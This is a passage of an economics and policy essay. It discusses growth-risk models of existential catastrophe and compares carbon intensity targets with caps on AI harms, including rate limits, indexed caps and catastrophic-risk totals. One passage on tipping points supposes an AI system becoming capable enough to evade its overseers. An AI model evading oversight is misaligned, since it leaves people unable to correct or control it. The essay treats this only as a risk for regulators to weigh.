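Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a world sent back to 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

If advanced technology never becomes safe, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Acceleration then can't raise the probability of catastrophe, but it can bring the date forward and, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, shorten civilisation's life expectancy. That would matter a great deal to the people alive at the time.

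### Why risk might fall as people get richer

So far, nothing in the model explains why the hazard should ever decline. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, then:

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = a constant × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that does both consumes as much as before and faces half the hazard. The model requires β to be larger than α, so a society with growing technology can always reduce the hazard without consuming less. If β were not larger, people could become safe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

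At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in the hazard an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution grows early in development and then declines. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety now.

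As in Jones's model, the result depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. In the long run, with economic growth of g a year, the hazard then falls each year by:

(β − α) × (γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) × g

With γ at 1.5 and growth of 2 per cent, the rate of decline is 0.4 per cent a year, so the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a hazard of 0.1 per cent today, which peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points, which is a modest benefit even though the model was built to show the benefit of speed. None of these figures is a forecast, because they chose some of the values to make the illustration clear.

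### When speed adds to risk

All this assumes that danger comes from having a technology. It may come from developing one, as with an experiment that could go wrong the first time someone tries it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and let the hazard depend on the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2<sup>ζ</sup> and halves the time, so the total hazard changes by a factor of:

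2<sup>ζ</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>ζ − 1</sup>

If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so speed doesn't change the total hazard. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried teams make more mistakes, doubling the speed doubles the total hazard. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces it by 29 per cent. When all risk is of this kind, stopping completely is safest.

A planner who responds to the danger can change these results. Once safety spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers the total hazard if ζ is less than 1 + β / (γ − 1), which is 5 with the values above. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result comes partly from assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment can't, because every laboratory needs its own.

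The planner's response is the weakest assumption when the model is applied to AI. In a counterexample from the same paper, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology grows. The hazard is A × x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years. If technology grows as (1 + t)<sup>0.5</sup>, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is e<sup>−2</sup>, or 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup>, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Advocates of slower AI development similarly believe that safety research needs calendar time and won't speed up just because AI progress does.

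In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, overstates this result by treating it as proof that slowing down is a mistake and that risk is something to outrun. According to a passage that 2PM itself quotes, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since strict safety policy is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model.

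### Objections to the model

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, Carl Shulman argues that the main dangers come from conflict and failures to cooperate. Governments that fear defeat may build dangerous weapons however rich their citizens are, in which case becoming richer wouldn't by itself bring safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise warn that the Kuznets curve may never appear if countries can't coordinate, or if AI systems' values become fixed before anyone can correct them.

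The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote *High risk, low reward*, also criticised the earlier draft. Harris (2023) describes the objections in *Summary*: technology rather than consumption drives the most serious risks, spending may not be enough to control them, and real governments may not choose the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model withstands the criticism because its hazard depends directly on technology. This change answers the objection about consumption, but they accept that poor policy could reverse their result. They also cite an argument by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that current policy is far from optimal.

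*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws the opposite lesson from models of this type. It notes that they predict societies will put more weight on safety as they get richer, and takes this as a reason to consider safety more important than faster growth, other things being equal.

The model's clearest result concerns all technologies speeding up together, but the proposals to pace AI would slow only AI. Vaccines and disease detection could keep improving while AI developers waited. The proposals also call for a delay, not permanent stagnation. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, as in the simulation, waiting a year for more advanced AI adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk from them. The delay lowers cumulative risk if safety research during that year reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that.

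## Does the case for intensity targets carry over to AI?

A government that limits carbon per unit of GDP lets emissions rise if its economy grows faster than forecast. The case for doing so rests on five premises:

1. The benefit grows with the denominator, so more GDP means that people are better off.
2. Growth is uncertain and outside the regulated party's control, so a fixed cap could penalise a country for an unexpected boom.
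3. Harm comes in small units that add up.
4. Someone can measure the harm.
5. Exceeding the expected total does only limited extra damage.

If all five premises are true, limiting the ratio spares people high costs and gives up little protection. They hold to different degrees for carbon, for frequent AI harms such as bad advice, and for AI catastrophe.

| Premise | Carbon | Frequent AI harms | AI catastrophe |
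|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benefit grows with the denominator | Mostly | Partly | Yes, but mostly through uses that don't cause the danger |
| 2. Growth is uncertain and uncontrolled | Yes for countries, less so for companies | Uncertain, but developers largely choose it | As for frequent harms |
| 3. Harm comes in small units | Yes | Mostly, except when systems fail together | No |
| 4. Harm is measurable | Yes | Yes, with better reporting | No, experts can only estimate it |
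| 5. Overshooting does limited damage | Yes over a year, no over decades | Usually | Unknown, and possibly not |

### Premise 1: the benefit grows with the denominator

People in a country whose output doubles usually live better, even though GDP leaves out a lot that matters. AI use is a rougher guide to benefit. People rarely keep using a service that does nothing for them, so a doubling of medical questions probably means that more people got useful answers. But an agent that fails at a task and retries it nine times has produced ten uses and perhaps no benefit.

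With catastrophic misuse, the benefit and the danger mostly come from different uses. Suppose an AI service is worth $50 billion a year to its users. Advanced virology accounts for $50 million of that, and for nearly all of the chance that someone builds a biological weapon with the service's help. If the developer restricts virology to vetted laboratories, it removes most of the danger and gives up at most a thousandth of the benefit. Growth in other uses, such as recipes and spreadsheets, therefore doesn't justify accepting a higher chance of an attack.

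Loss of control is harder to separate in this way, because the agents that do the most valuable work may also be able to do the most damage.

### Premise 2: growth is uncertain and outside the regulated party's control

No government can set its country's GDP. But *Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) warns that if a target applies to an industry or a product, companies might expand to earn a larger allowance. A target for AI would probably apply in this way.

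AI developers largely control how fast they grow. They decide how much computing power to buy, what to charge, how much to give away and when to let agents work unsupervised. They can't predict demand exactly, but they can hold it down with higher prices, waiting lists or usage limits. Anthropic's six-week training delay suggests a developer can also slow its own progress. A limit that rises with use would therefore do less to protect developers from bad luck than to reward them for expanding, much as carbon intensity rules subsidise output.

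Some growth is outside any one developer's control. For example, other businesses build products on a developer's models, and the number of attackers may rise. But more attackers are a reason for a stricter limit.

Newell and Pizer make this point more generally. Loosening a limit when output grows makes sense if growth raises the cost of each cut in pollution. The advantage of loosening it shrinks, and can disappear, if growth also raises the value of each cut. Both seem likely for AI. As models become more capable, safeguards may cost more to build, but each failure they prevent would have done more damage.

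### Premise 3: harm comes in small units that add up

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever chimney it comes from, so we can add up the damage from different sources. The harm from most bad AI advice adds up the same way. If two people get wrong answers about the dose of a drug, the total harm is the harm to one plus the harm to the other.

Insurers have to know when this stops being true, because 10,000 losses on the same day could bankrupt a company that could easily pay for them over ten years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes three ways AI losses can pile up. Many businesses may depend on one tool, so its failure hurts them all. An outside event, such as a court ruling that makes more developers liable, may raise everyone's losses together. Agents from different companies, such as two banks, may also interact badly.

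The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 100 agents can form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. If each pair carries the same small risk, risk per agent rises elevenfold. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, one point in AI's favour is that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which leaves less time for hidden shared weaknesses to build up.

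A catastrophe doesn't come in small units, so a rate per use means little for it.

### Premise 4: someone can measure the harm

Countries calculate most of their carbon dioxide emissions from records of the fuel they burn. Frequent AI harms are recorded much less well, but Waymo's crash figures show that a company can produce a meaningful rate if it has to report incidents and publishes how much its system is used.

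*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts catastrophic risk from AI with the risk of flying, which analysts can calculate from past accidents and known types of failure. For AI, they mostly have to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. Even assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 5 per cent for each of the 24 risks, and above 10 per cent for five of them.

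Forecasting platforms gave broadly similar answers, within a factor of ten. These estimates are far too imprecise to check whether a developer has cut its risk per use by 20 per cent, but they could still show that total risk was above a strict limit.

A regulator may also know the average harm without knowing who causes it. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) studies this problem for a harmful product that the regulator can tax or restrict in any way. If the regulator judges each policy by its worst possible result, the best policy is a ceiling on how much each person can buy. A tax could fail because the people who do the most harm may also be the most willing to pay. The US sets such a ceiling on monthly purchases of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine.

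The same reasoning applies to AI, since a higher subscription price wouldn't deter a terrorist. But Kang's ceiling applies to each buyer, so it supports limits on how much dangerous help each user can get more directly than it supports a cap on the whole industry. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows whether the buyers who most want the product do more or less harm than others.

### Premise 5: exceeding the expected total does limited extra damage

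Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways to control pollution when the regulator doesn't know what cutting it will cost. If the regulator fixes the quantity, it knows how much pollution there will be but not how much the cuts will cost. If it sets a price instead, such as a tax per tonne, the amount of pollution is uncertain, because companies stop cutting when the next cut would cost more than the tax.

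Let c be how fast the cost of each further cut rises as companies cut more. Let b be how fast the damage from each further unit rises as they pollute more. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, the expected advantage of the fixed price is:

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

If damage rises more steeply than cost, b is larger than c, the result is negative and the fixed quantity is better.

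Suppose each successive cut costs $1 million more than the last, so c is 1, and every cut turns out to cost $10 million more than the regulator expected. The losses in the table are relative to what the regulator would have chosen with perfect information.

| | Damage rises slowly (b = 0.25) | Damage rises steeply (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best increase in pollution, given the higher cost | 8 units | 2 units |
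| Increase under the fixed quantity | 0 units | 0 units |
| Loss from the fixed quantity | $40 million | $10 million |
| Increase under the fixed price | 10 units | 10 units |
| Loss from the fixed price | $2.5 million | $160 million |

Companies that face a fixed price pollute 10 units more in both cases, because they respond to the price, not the damage. That increase is close to the right amount when damage rises slowly, but it does great harm when damage rises steeply. Weitzman's example of steeply rising damage is a river that is about to become too dirty for swimming.

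*Does uncertainty justify intensity emission caps?* (Quirion, 2005) extends the 1974 model and finds that an intensity target gives the same result as a tax if only output is uncertain, and the same result as a cap if only the cost of cutting emissions is uncertain. Quirion concludes that a cap is better where damage has a threshold. He also concludes that an intensity target is rarely the best of the three, which Newell and Pizer attribute to his assumption that output perfectly predicts what emissions would be without any policy. Without that assumption, they find that intensity targets are better than caps for some countries and worse for others.

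Severe uncertainty about costs is another reason to fix the quantity. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, finds that the best permit system is more efficient than the best tax when regulators can't put reliable probabilities on how steeply the cost of cutting emissions will rise. AI developers may be in a similar position, since nobody knows what it would cost to make far more capable systems safe.

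### What carbon's build-up implies for AI

Carbon dioxide satisfies the fifth premise over a year but not over a century. Robinson (2009) explains in *The Performance of Intensity Caps under Uncertainty* that the damage depends on how much carbon dioxide has built up in the air, which one year's emissions change only slightly. The UN climate panel's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. If the world emitted 44 billion tonnes in a year instead of an expected 40 billion, the extra 4 billion would warm it by about 0.002°C.

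If this happened every year for 25 years, the extra warming would be 0.045°C and would last for centuries. To stop warming at any chosen level, countries also have to limit their total emissions over all time. An intensity limit that stays above zero can't do this, because emissions continue for as long as the economy does. The comparison with carbon therefore supports flexibility from year to year and a fixed total in the long run.

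Most of the frequent harms from AI don't build up like this. Last year's bad medical advice doesn't usually make this year's more dangerous, so 10 per cent more bad answers do about 10 per cent more harm. But yearly risks of catastrophe do accumulate. Dangerous models with public weights accumulate too, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Tipping points

The case for capping total harm is clearest where harm has a tipping point. Suppose security teams can repair 500 serious computer breaches a month, and any further breaches go unrepaired and help attackers break into more systems. A regulator sets a limit on breaches per agent-hour that should allow 400 a month. If agents work 50 per cent more hours than forecast, that limit allows 600, which is more than the teams can repair. A cap on total breaches would stay at 400 however many hours agents worked.

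The severity of a disaster doesn't by itself create a tipping point. Raising the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 to 3 per cent adds as much expected harm as raising it from 1 to 2 per cent, however many people would die. Weitzman's result favours a fixed quantity only if risk rises steeply with something a regulator can limit, such as the capability of AI systems or the number of them working unsupervised.

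That is plausible for loss of control. The harm a system does may go from small to very large once it becomes just capable enough to evade its overseers. But nobody knows where this point lies, which makes it harder to agree on a limit. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to pool enough money to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when people didn't know how much was enough, even among those who wanted it to succeed.

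### A rate limit that tightens as use grows

Frequent AI harms satisfy most of the five premises and catastrophe satisfies few of them, so no single kind of limit suits both. One compromise is to limit harm per use and tighten the limit as use grows:

permitted rate = starting rate × (starting use / current use)<sup>k</sup>

If k is 0, the rate never changes. If k is 1, the rate falls by the same factor that use grows, so the limit caps total harm. The company in the earlier example starts with 100 million agent-hours and 100 serious harms a year, and its hours grow 4.6-fold each year.

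| k | Permitted harms per million agent-hours after three years | Permitted total harms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,734 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 987 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 158 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 100 |

The Netherlands tightened a rate limit in a simpler way. Robinson reports that from 2005, its limits on nitrogen oxides per unit of energy or output became stricter every year, regardless of how fast output grew.

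In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes safeguards for AI companies' internal systems that tighten when capability surges and relax when progress slows. Some banking rules similarly require banks to hold more capital during credit booms. The strictness of the safeguards would depend partly on a model's training compute, multiplied by scores for its autonomy and reach. Mehta warns that companies might hide their progress, manipulate the scores, or rush to pass milestones before stricter rules apply.

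The scores also have a weakness as a limit on total risk. They compare each model with the most autonomous or most widely used one in the industry, so if every model's reach doubles, no score for reach changes. Relaxing safeguards when progress slows is questionable too, because existing models remain just as dangerous.

Any limit that tightens with growth raises the problem of whose growth to count. If the limit depends on each company's own use, the most popular service gets the strictest limit even if it is the safest, and its users may leave for a more dangerous rival. Companies would also have a reason to split up. With k at 0.5, ten companies that each have a tenth of the use would together be allowed 3.2 times as much harm as one company with all of it. If the limit depends on the whole industry's use, a small, careful company has to meet a stricter standard because its rivals grew.

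A regulator could instead review the limit every few months. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, find that regular updates can make tradable quantity limits better than prices, but that prices can be better if political "noise" drives some of the updates. An automatic formula avoids the noise, but it can't take account of new evidence about the harm.

### A cap partly indexed to benefit

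A second compromise works like a partly indexed carbon target, with an AI system's benefit in place of GDP:

permitted harm = fixed allowance + r × benefit

Suppose a regulator expects a medical model to prevent 10,000 deaths a year and is willing to let it cause 100. It could set the limit at 60 deaths plus 0.004 for each death prevented.

| Deaths prevented | Fixed cap | Partly indexed cap | Fully proportional limit |
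|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 120 | 150 |

In Newell and Pizer's model, a limit of this form is never worse than a fixed cap if the regulator chooses both numbers correctly. As with carbon, the index adds little if it is only weakly correlated with unexpected changes in the cost of reducing harm. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit achieves 9 per cent of the gain that perfect information about costs would allow, compared with 49 per cent with a correlation of 0.7.

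The difficulty for AI is finding an index that developers can't inflate. Government statisticians measure GDP, but developers would supply much of the evidence about the benefits of their own systems, and each additional benefit they claimed would let them do more harm. Independent trials could check claims about a medical model, but a similar trial is hard to imagine for a general assistant that hundreds of millions of people use for different things.

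A partly indexed cap also lets benefits to some people justify harm to others who never chose the risk.

### Rates for frequent harms and a total for catastrophe

The third option is to use both kinds of limit. A regulator could cap the rate of bad advice, crashes or lost files among comparable uses, and separately cap the whole industry's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe.

Companies shouldn't be able to offset catastrophic risk by preventing ordinary deaths. If only expected deaths counted, preventing 100 ordinary deaths would offset a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. The United Kingdom faced a similar problem when some companies had intensity targets for greenhouse gases and others had caps. According to Robinson, the two groups could trade only if there was no net flow of permits from companies with intensity targets to those with caps. Otherwise, growth among companies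 with intensity targets could have weakened the caps.

Some failures would be hard to classify. If a faulty update makes a chatbot give dangerous advice to a million people on the same day, each case looks like one of the frequent harms, but together they could be a catastrophe. The rules would have to define when harms with a shared cause count as one event.

The greatest obstacle is deciding who sets the total allowable risk and who gets a share of it. Developers currently judge for themselves what risk is acceptable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for validating those decisions before release. Dividing a total is contentious even when an authority exists. Robinson describes disputes in the European Union over how to share each country's carbon cap among industries and plants. The carbon market also began with too many permits, and their price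 crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. If a regulator issued too many permits for catastrophic risk, a catastrophe might happen before it could tighten the cap.

An auction would avoid arguments about who deserves free permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a proposal in which countries cap their total production of computing power and robots, sell tradable permits to the highest bidders, and distribute the revenue to citizens. But the highest bidders may not be the safest developers. Inspectors also can't count a 1-in-100,000 share of catastrophic risk the way they can count chips and robots.

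Whoever ran such a system would have a lot of power. Mehta warns that a government could misuse safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, punish those it disliked, or force them to build in secret access. He suggests legal limits on the use of the data, judicial review, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them.

Companies and countries also have a reason to wait for others to act first. As Mengesha points out, everyone benefits from a safer world, but only those that slow down bear the disadvantages of doing so. A government could begin by dividing a national limit among its own developers, but this wouldn't limit the world's total risk unless other countries with advanced AI did the same.
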